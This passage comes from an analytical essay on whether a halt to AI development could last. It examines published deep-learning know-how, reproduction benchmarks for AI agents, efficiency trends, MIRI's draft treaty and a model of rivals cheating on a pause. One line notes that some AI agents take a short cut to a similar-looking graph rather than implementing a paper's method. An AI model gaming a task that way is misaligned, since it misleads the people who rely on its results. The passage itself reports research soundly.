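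Even documents that few people had seen were hard to withdraw from public access. Between 1999 and 2006, American intelligence agencies and the Air Force quietly removed thousands of declassified records from the open shelves of the US National Archives. A historian noticed because he had copies of some of them, and the State Department had published others in its own volumes.

To suppress deep learning, a government would have to withdraw textbooks, papers and code that millions of people have already downloaded, and none of these cases suggests that it could. It would have a better chance of suppressing unpublished discoveries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting research on AI algorithms as well as large training runs. This could make secrets last longer than they did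 in cryptography, where outsiders were free to research the same problems. According to the waiting-time formula, cutting the number of groups working on a problem from a thousand to ten would make the average wait a hundred times longer, provided that the ban removed able and less able groups equally and that no state ran a large secret programme.

AI companies' private training recipes are the part of today's AI know-how most like GCHQ's secret. But GCHQ's cryptographers had agreed to lifelong secrecy and had no rival employer to join, while AI engineers often move between competing companies and take what they know with them.

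## The published record of deep learning, and attempts to rebuild from it

Private recipes are only part of what a developer needs to build a modern AI system. Researchers have published much of the rest, and several groups have tested how much of it can be reproduced from the published record by people or by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor. These tests give some direct evidence on the rebuild time R for the explicit knowledge in AI.

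### What anyone can read, run or download

Textbooks cover the basic ideas. *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, came out in 2016, is free to read online and is in university libraries worldwide. It was published a year before the transformer, the network design that today's language models use, but Google researchers published that design in full and later textbooks explain it.

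*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a small language model and everything needed to train it into 200 lines of Python. The code consists of a tokenizer that gives each letter a number, a routine that calculates how the error changes with each weight, a transformer, a rule that adjusts the weights, and a loop that repeats the process. The program trains on a list of 32,000 first names and learns to generate similar ones.

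The model has 4,192 weights. It chooses among 27 tokens, the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The program measures error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so blind guessing, which gives each token a probability of 1/27, has an error of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the error falls to about 2.37, and the program prints invented names such as "kamon" and "karai". The code fits on about four sheets of paper, so a library could preserve it without electricity.

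Karpathy writes that everything the file leaves out "is just efficiency." The file does contain the full algorithm, but efficiency accounts for most of the engineering in a real system. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had about 1.6 billion weights, nearly 400,000 times as many as microgpt, and later models have hundreds of billions. Training them requires code that divides each calculation among thousands of chips, which microgpt's 200 lines don't include.

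Karpathy had already rebuilt GPT-2 itself in 2024, with little trouble from gaps in the published record. OpenAI's paper left out most of the training settings, so he took settings from the later GPT-3 paper. The company never released the training text, so he used a different public collection of web pages. The training run took 24 hours on eight H100 chips and cost $672.

Some developers publish their whole process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has released successive versions of its OLMo model with the training text, code, logs and copies of the weights from different stages of training. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did much the same in 2025 with Apertus, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The example run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP described earlier has the same number of weights and tokens, so a run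 of that size is already fully documented. The largest private runs of 2025 probably used more than fifty times as much compute.

A few teams have also written down experience that usually stays tacit. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training its OPT-175B model on 992 chips. Over about two months, they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and when the error shot up, they went back to an earlier copy of the weights and reduced the step size. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a guide of more than 200 pages on training its small model SmolLM3. The team had to start again after a trillion tokens because chips that shared a calculation had all begun with the same random numbers. Later engineers can avoid that mistake by reading about it, but they will still have to diagnose mistakes that nobody has described.

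Finally, anyone can download trained weights. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released many open-weight models, and so have Meta, Google and OpenAI. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a memory card. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs less than 14 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer.

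### Where the copies are, and how they decay

In February 2020 GitHub, the largest host of public code, copied its active public projects onto film for long-term preservation and stored the reels in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. This Arctic Code Vault holds 21 terabytes, and its makers expect the film to last a thousand years. GitHub made the copy after the release of GPT-2's code and the main deep learning libraries, but before GPT-3. It left out large binary files, so the vault doesn't contain the weights of any useful model.

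Software Heritage, a non-profit archive in Paris, copies public code continuously and holds more than 20 billion source files. It is far more up to date than the film in the mine, but its copies are on computer storage that somebody has to power and replace.

Material outside such archives disappears quickly. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. The higher estimate in *Technically Lost* is for dead links, and a link can break when its page has only moved. Link rot is most dangerous to code and data that few people used, because fewer copies exist elsewhere. The only copy of an obscure training script may be on a former student's web page.

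Old code can also survive but fail to run. Many deep learning papers of the early 2010s used Theano, a library whose developers in Montreal stopped major work on it in 2017. Much of the code from those years was in Python 2, which lost official support in 2020. An engineer who wants to run it today must recreate the old software or translate the program, which is tedious but feasible because the programs are plain text and the documentation of both languages survives. Files of weights are simpler still because they are essentially labelled lists of numbers. Obsolete formats would therefore slow a restart after twenty years but not prevent it, provided somebody had kept copying the files to new disks.

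### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies used to publish more. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described most leading developers as having a "high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because the most capable young researchers wanted to build a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish.

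AI companies began sharing less when their research became a valuable product. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its March 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers for six months. Meta let people download its Llama models, but offers its newer Muse Spark through its own online service.

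Companies therefore keep three kinds of know-how largely private. The first is the exact recipe for the biggest runs. The second is data work, meaning how they filter and mix the text, and the examples and practice tasks they pay specialists to write for the second phase of training. The third is skill in running very large jobs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, calls training at this scale "notoriously unstable". It describes a case in which researchers trained BERT, an earlier language model. The original arrangement of the network worked well with 336 million weights, but at 752 million they had to rearrange it to keep training stable, a problem that tests on the smaller model would not have revealed.

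These secrets have not lasted long. For four of OpenAI's advances, the table gives the first comparable model whose weights a developer shared with outsiders:

| OpenAI model | What OpenAI disclosed | First comparable model with shared weights | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and a small version; it withheld the largest weights until November | OpenGPT-2, by two Brown University graduates, August 2019 | 6 months |
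| GPT-3, May 2020 | A long paper, but no weights | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022, for approved researchers only | 24 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results and almost nothing about the method | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | The general idea of training a model to reason at length | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Secrecy explains little of the variation in how long each model took to match. GPT-3 took the longest, even though OpenAI described it in more detail than GPT-4 or o1, probably because few organisations then had the chips and the desire to try. Many laboratories were already working on reasoning models when o1 appeared. OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but DeepSeek published its own, so a working method was public within four months of o1's release.

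R for private know-how could be longer after a halt. The companies in the table had experienced staff, could hire people from their rivals, and could study the secret model's answers or even train on them. A team starting after a long halt might have none of these advantages. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its inventor explains it freely.

### Tests of rebuilding from papers

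*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the longest test by a human reader. Raff, working alone, tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, and succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent.

He then looked for features that distinguished the successes. A paper's age made no difference, although the oldest dated from 1984. That is encouraging for preserving methods in print, but most of the papers came from after 2000 and Raff had worked in the field throughout. Success was most strongly related to the number of times he had to read a paper before he could write the program. Whether the authors answered his emails also mattered a great deal, which suggests that they had unwritten knowledge that a group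 restarting AI research after two generations could not ask them for.

More recently, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave this kind of test to AI agents, which had to replicate 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and write all the code themselves. The original authors helped to divide the work into 8,316 requirements, which a language model marked as met or not. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. Both the people and o1 had clarifications from each paper's authors, which the published record doesn't include.

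Scores on the same test have since risen, though not dramatically. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 29.45 per cent for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 33.73 per cent for their own system, which ran on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. Each attempt had one chip for 24 hours. Their system kept plans, experiment logs and diagnoses of failures in shared files. Its score fell by 6.41 points when they removed this shared record, much as laboratories do worse when they lose their notes on what has already failed.

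Agents miss details even when they have the whole paper. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) broke 30 papers into 1,491 specific instructions and checked whether agents' code followed them, without running the code. The best combination of model and software averaged 0.301, where 1 means the code is completely faithful. Agents did best with single numbers, such as a step size, and worst with experimental procedures that involve several linked choices. Much of the code could presumably run without error while doing something different from what the paper described, just as a builder who followed Vitruvius would have made a different concrete.

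Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how much the missing materials matter. They chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference, picked one result from each, and gave agents the paper and whatever its authors had released. They also estimated how common each level of release was in a larger sample.

| What the authors released | Share of papers in the larger sample | Best agent's success rate |
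|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code, though the data are public | 13% | 15% |

Weighted by how common each group is, these rates average about 30 per cent. The fall from 41 to 15 per cent suggests that losing code and weights makes rebuilding much harder, although the papers in each group also differed in other ways. Agents failed on most papers even when everything was available. Their failed attempts used, on average, only 29 per cent of the computing time allowed, and the most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Better working habits would have prevented many of the failures.

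These scores are also weaker evidence about today's strongest models than about the models tested. Salunkhe and colleagues used three open-weight models and Muse Spark 1.2, and the best model Hu and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People working with agents did not fully reproduce most papers either. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from one conference. They fully reproduced 266, or 12 per cent, and verified at least one claim in 51 per cent. They disproved or disputed at least one claim in 23 per cent, so some failures came from errors in the papers, which careful archiving would not fix.

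A restart would also need sciences other than AI, for example to make chips. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested ten current systems, including one that used GPT-6 Astra, on 93 tasks from published papers in subjects such as photonics, chemistry and materials science. The best system met the standard for a full reproduction on 13 tasks, although the highest average score for partial progress was 59 per cent. The systems often built and ran a sound model but failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim.

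All these tests probably overstate how hard it would be to rebuild AI as a whole. A replicator must reproduce a particular published result, whereas an AI developer can use any method that works and drop papers that prove unreliable. Most papers aren't needed to rebuild AI. On the other hand, the experiments were small, and the people and agents in these tests could use standard software libraries that already contain much of the field's know-how.

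### Agents that train models

In other tests, agents train a model without having to match a paper. *Training a language model from scratch with e-INFRA AI agents* (Slanináková, 2026) describes one such project on Czech research computers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a much larger trial in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model called nanoGPT. They made 153 attempts, each using eight H200 chips, and some lasted eight days. In both projects the agents started from a training program that already worked, so they were improving a method rather than recovering one.

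Agents have also attempted the second phase of training, which turns a network that predicts text into a useful assistant. In one test, each agent had ten hours with a single H100 GPU. The best agent's models reached an average score of 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions finished by the models' makers. *AutoTrainess* (2026) improved on such attempts by giving an agent tools with engineers' rules of thumb about training built in, which let the agent use some of the engineers' skill without having acquired it.

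*Athanor* (2026) takes a similar approach to running experiments. Its designers found that unaided agents spend hours fixing the training software and rebuild the same infrastructure for every experiment. Their system runs, measures and restarts experiments automatically, so the agent only has to decide what to try. If software like this survives a halt, a new team will need less of the old engineers' experience, at least for runs of the size the software was built to handle.

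### AI models as stores of know-how

A textbook preserves knowledge only for people who can understand it, but a model that can write training code can also apply that knowledge. It can answer a beginner's questions, adapt an old method to new chips, and try again when the program fails. The Byzantines' written records could not operate a siphon or show a sailor how hot the oil should be, and no other earlier technology in this history left behind anything comparable to such a model.

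Experiments with ordinary software suggest how much a model can restore. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for about $20,000. As the programmer antirez pointed out, the agents had no access to the internet or to other compilers' source code, so their knowledge of how to write one came mainly from their weights. But they could check their work against an existing compiler.

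Epoch AI had AI models recreate whole programs from their behaviour, without access to the code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The original program may have been in the model's training data, which weakens the result as a test of ability but doesn't matter to someone trying to recover a lost program. Models also rebuilt programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation doesn't explain all the results.

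Models may be able to store some tacit knowledge too. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters to redo experiments from papers and fill in details the papers had left out. The resulting model, Faraday, directed GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. According to an automated judge, Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 60 per cent of tasks from fields it had not trained on. Human experts also preferred its work in cases where the judge had rated it higher. It was more likely than the other models to implement the method a paper described, instead of taking a short cut to a similar-looking graph.

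Faraday's advantage was modest, averaging 6 to 8 per cent, and each experiment had to fit into an hour on one-seventh of a chip. Still, researchers usually acquire this kind of judgement by working with a supervisor, whereas anyone with a copy of Faraday's file can use it. Nobody has shown that a model has the equivalent skill for a frontier training run. Companies that use their own models to manage such runs are the most likely to have a model with that skill, and they don't release the weights.

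A government would have to delete the weights to remove this store of know-how. It could order companies to erase their private models, which are kept in a limited number of guarded places, but it could not recall every copy of an open-weight model, because people also keep compressed and altered versions on private disks under other names. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network.

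Withdrawn data has stayed in use too. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces, but researchers kept using copies and datasets derived from it. A ban could still remove models from the main websites and make them harder for most people to obtain, but it would do little to stop a state or a determined group that had already saved a copy.

Developers could instead try to remove knowledge of how AI works from models. Researchers can suppress chosen knowledge in a trained model, but a little further training often restores it. Removing the subject from the training text works better, though only for new models. A government can't apply either method to copies of a model that other people already have.

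### Backpropagation and the lean years

Deep learning was neglected for long periods in the past. Its central method, backpropagation, works backwards from a network's error to calculate how that error changes with each weight. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published the underlying idea in 1960 and 1961, for problems such as planning a rocket's flight path. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described a general version for computers, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed a form of it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun separately developed similar methods in the mid-1980s. Backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

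The essential mathematics of backpropagation was in print for about 25 years before most neural network researchers took it up. Several of its inventors did not know about the earlier work, which was in other fields or in theses that few people read. An archive would not have helped them much, because they didn't know there was anything to look for. But so many separate inventions suggest that backpropagation is fairly easy to find for people who know calculus and have a computer. If every record of it disappeared, somebody would probably invent it again.

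For most of that time, few people were looking. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved strict limits on simple networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Interest and funding moved to other kinds of AI. Both returned after 1986 and fell again from the mid-1990s, when rival methods gave better results on the small datasets of the time and were easier to analyse. Neural network papers became hard to publish, although banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques.

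The second revival was quick. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, trained on two gaming graphics cards, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. The network's basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. The new ingredients were faster chips, 1.2 million labelled images and a few improvements that made large networks easier to train.

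Neural networks never quite became a dormant technology, because a few groups kept working on them and training students. Nobody prohibited their work, and they needed little equipment. A halt could stop large training runs more completely than neglect did. But the neglect lasted because most researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and nobody is likely to think that again after the successes of the 2020s.

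### What would have to disappear

For each part of AI know-how other than chips, the table sets out what would have to vanish for people to lose it, and the nearest evidence on how long it would take to rebuild:

| Layer | What would have to disappear | Evidence on rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ideas | Every textbook, paper and short program, and everyone who remembers them | Several people invented backpropagation separately between 1960 and 1986 |
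| Code and published recipes | Public archives, private copies and the papers | Hours to weeks for one program with an AI agent's help; several days or more for an expert to replicate one paper |
| Private recipes | The files and staff of a few companies | Rivals took 4 to 24 months to match OpenAI's advances |
| Skill in very large runs | A few thousand people, and any models that have learned from their work | No direct evidence |
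| Data | All large collections of text | Short while the web exists, since substitutes work |
| Trained weights | Every copy on every disk | Weeks to months for a new run, once the other layers are in place |

While civilisation lasts, only private recipes and skill in large training runs are in serious danger of being lost. But suppose a war or pandemic destroyed most of industry and left 10,000 copies of an open-weight model on disks that nobody maintained. If a tenth of the remaining disks failed each year, about 50 copies would still work after fifty years. If a fifth failed each year, the chance that any copy still worked by then would be only 13 per cent. Disks also fail faster as they age, so the weights would probably be gone within a century unless somebody had the electricity and motivation to copy them.

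Printed books would last much longer than computers, and so should the film reels of code that GitHub stored on Svalbard. The reels include instructions that a person can read with a magnifying lens, but survivors would need a computer to turn the rest back into working programs. They would therefore probably still have the basic ideas for centuries after the last machine able to use them had stopped working.

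Those ideas would not be much use until people could make chips again, which would take far longer than relearning the software. The path from the first transistor in 1947 to the network that won the 2012 contest took 65 years, in a world that was already industrial and at least partly at peace. A society with good libraries could avoid many of the original mistakes, but it would have fewer people and might have less easily mined fuel and ore. Losing every book on AI as well would probably add little to the time needed. People discovered the mathematics of backpropagation within about twenty years of building the first electronic computers, and a society that had rebuilt its computers would have plenty of time to rediscover it before its chips were fast enough to train a large model.

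## Models and proposals on how long a halt could last

Almost all of this knowledge would still be in circulation when a halt began, so how long the halt could last depends partly on what happens to the methods afterwards. If researchers keep improving them, a given capability needs less compute each year and more groups can reach it. If research stops but people preserve the methods, the compute needed stays the same. If skills fade, a group that starts again needs more compute than the original developers did, because it wastes some on mistakes.

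### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Most proposals limit the size of training runs, because inspectors can find large clusters of chips more easily than they can find ideas. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and that a treaty bans runs above 10^24. Developers would have to make training a hundred times more efficient before they could reach the capability legally. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes

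years = ln 100 / ln r.

The last column of the table gives the time until the same capability needs only 10^22 FLOP, a run small enough for a handful of chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 23 |
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 97 |
| None | Never by this route | Never by this route |

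Even in the last row, a group could still break the law and train a model above the limit. If skills decayed and the resulting waste raised the compute needed for a run by 10 per cent a year, a run that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP after twenty years. The group would need the extra compute only until it had relearned the work, so decay adds to the rebuild time R without permanently raising the compute needed.

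How long a compute limit works depends as much on how far it is set below what a dangerous model needs as on how fast that need falls. If governments set the limit at half of what such a model needs, and the need falls threefold a year, the margin is gone in under eight months. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, which is surely right for published methods but less certain for skill in very large training runs.

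### Where the threefold figure comes from

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* traces the threefold figure to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only the first phase of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the hundredfold margin in the example would last 2.5 to 7.9 years. With updated data, the interval for the yearly fall widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, so the margin would last one to eleven years.

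Three newer estimates, all from 2025, have central values of about 3-fold, 6-fold and 16-fold a year. Epoch AI's author puts the current rate at around 10-fold, counting both phases of training, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the original estimate with Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using open-weight models. These last three figures imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess and another comes from the price of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training.

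All these estimates rely on records of past models. Some researchers pick a level of performance and plot how much compute successive models needed to reach it. Others fit an equation that relates performance to compute and time. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and a test that separated the models of 2019 may be too easy to separate those of 2025. The equations can also go wrong by assuming every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's author accepts that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was in one of his own papers. If the full ninefold correction applied to the threefold figure, the margin in the example would last about 38 years instead of 4.2.

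### Gains that depend on scale

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year for six years, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would have used its compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. One explanation is better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add text written by stronger models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took 3 per cent of the compute.

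Distillation would matter during a halt because existing models could still be used to train new ones. It makes existing capabilities easier to copy but doesn't create capabilities that no model has yet. It would therefore weaken limits on the spread of today's capabilities much faster than limits meant to prevent AGI.

The other explanation is that some improvements help large runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and one twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP and adding other improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

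On this account, researchers made a few discoveries whose benefits grew as companies paid for larger training runs, so measured efficiency could keep rising without new discoveries. A cap on compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, even if nobody restricted research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version, in which better methods raise capability only while training runs are large enough to use them, so capability soon levels off if compute stops growing.

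There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend to runs with 100,000 times more compute. The experiments also left out the second phase of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies were paying for large runs. Under a long limit on compute, they might look for methods that work best in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The past rate of improvement at small scale could then be a poor guide to the rate during a halt, when every ambitious researcher would be working at that scale.

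### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty to restrict AI compute and research. Scher and colleagues aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, and to halt AI development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the rules worldwide.

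New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, including the 6.3 × 10^24 example described earlier. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would have no oversight. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

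Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which assumes the chips run close to their full rated speed. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would take about 18 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take five years. So the owner of a legal but unmonitored cluster could not get far past the limits without better methods.

The arrangement soon fails if methods improve, so the draft also restricts research. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, inspectors would have to lower the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to keep the same assurance, and then start watching home computers. A sudden advance could be worse. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn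 from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing research that the coalition prohibited outright. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general ability. The draft cites the born-secret rule for nuclear information as a precedent.

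Enforcement depends on how many people inspectors would have to follow. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute, and they give figures for several overlapping groups:

| Group | Estimated number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory would trust with the compute for a frontier model | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
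| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 contributors listed for six well-known models and allows for companies that publish no such list. It is probably too low now, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that AI companies have been almost doubling their staff each year. The small numbers at the top of the table are less reassuring than they seem because they count people who can run an enormous project, which inspectors would probably notice anyway. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could look for an entirely different approach to AI, and these researchers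 would be the hardest to find. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

The draft is meant to prevent new knowledge and doesn't depend on anyone forgetting what is already public. In some ways it would preserve existing knowledge. Engineers could still train models just below 10^24 FLOP, using methods from an approved list, which inspectors would have to understand and keep up to date. Companies would keep running existing models for customers. The only knowledge likely to fade would be skill in the largest training runs and private recipes that no one was using.

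Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last for decades, and admit that it may not hold for as long as necessary. On Yudkowsky and Soares's companion website, the page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers "No", because researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually or somebody would get round the ban. Researchers might find such methods by learning more about how today's models work. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat a halt as a way to buy time, which they hope people will use to develop biotechnology that makes future researchers much more intelligent.

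### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Its recommended course, Plan A, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release on 9 July and said its authors believe people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI continues to advance under supervision until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. The two countries then pause until 2040. The plan forbids the very rapid progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research.

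*Total research transparency would be nice* calls research transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. Everyone would publish their AI research, so each government could see the other's work. Algorithms would still spread, but the plan aims to limit how many new ones are developed. Companies would have less reason to look for better methods if their rivals could read about them immediately. Most improvement would come from larger training runs, which inspectors can measure.

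A critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that letting researchers talk freely leaves the most dangerous route open, because one of them may publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would then be useless. The critic would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances, make leaks a serious crime, and put Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories.

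Another participant objected to that alternative because, if the laboratories discovered such an algorithm, both governments would know it and each could secretly run it. The critic replied that this would still be slightly better than the whole world having it. Kokotajlo was open to restrictions on what researchers may tell each other if the political will appeared, but worried that the restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe.

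The disagreement is about how likely such an algorithm is. One defender of Plan A thought it unlikely because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure describes a period when compute was growing quickly, and even if it is right, it is weak evidence about a single rare discovery. In the earlier example, a single hundredfold improvement would use up the whole margin at once, though the transformer's gain was only 7.2-fold. Secrecy might not prevent the discovery, since outsiders independently found public-key cryptography within a few years of GCHQ, although they were free to look for it.

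Other participants preferred longer delays. One thought that heavy restrictions on chip supply, with no attempt to stop algorithmic research, might produce a delay of 15 to 30 years. For a hundredfold margin to last that long, the compute needed could fall no faster than 1.36-fold a year for 15 years, or 1.17-fold a year for 30. Nearly every published estimate is faster than that, so the proposal depends on scarce compute slowing research as well as training. The evidence on scale gives some support for that, but nobody has tested it.

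### How long rivals would keep to a pause

These calculations leave out whether governments would want to keep their promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both stopped improving AI but continue safety research. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumes while the leader remains halted, it will eventually catch up. The leader's response window is the time this takes, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

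A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up. But both countries go on installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later advances faster. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it began after a year, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years. The catch-up time shrinks even though neither country has broken the agreement in the meantime and the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

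A shorter window requires more monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer, and 1.0 if both race. Suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. A cheat avoids discovery throughout a window of w months with probability e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. Compliance is at least as good when

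m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring also costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So m can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, and the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, in this example, the two countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection.

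| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research by the follower that matches the leader's | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy | Never |

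Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore worth more. Month 31.8 differs in meaning from the other dates because the example assumes a 36-month pause, and by that month the scheduled restart is too close for a cheat to catch up first. With cheap monitoring, then, cooperation never breaks down within the period the model covers.

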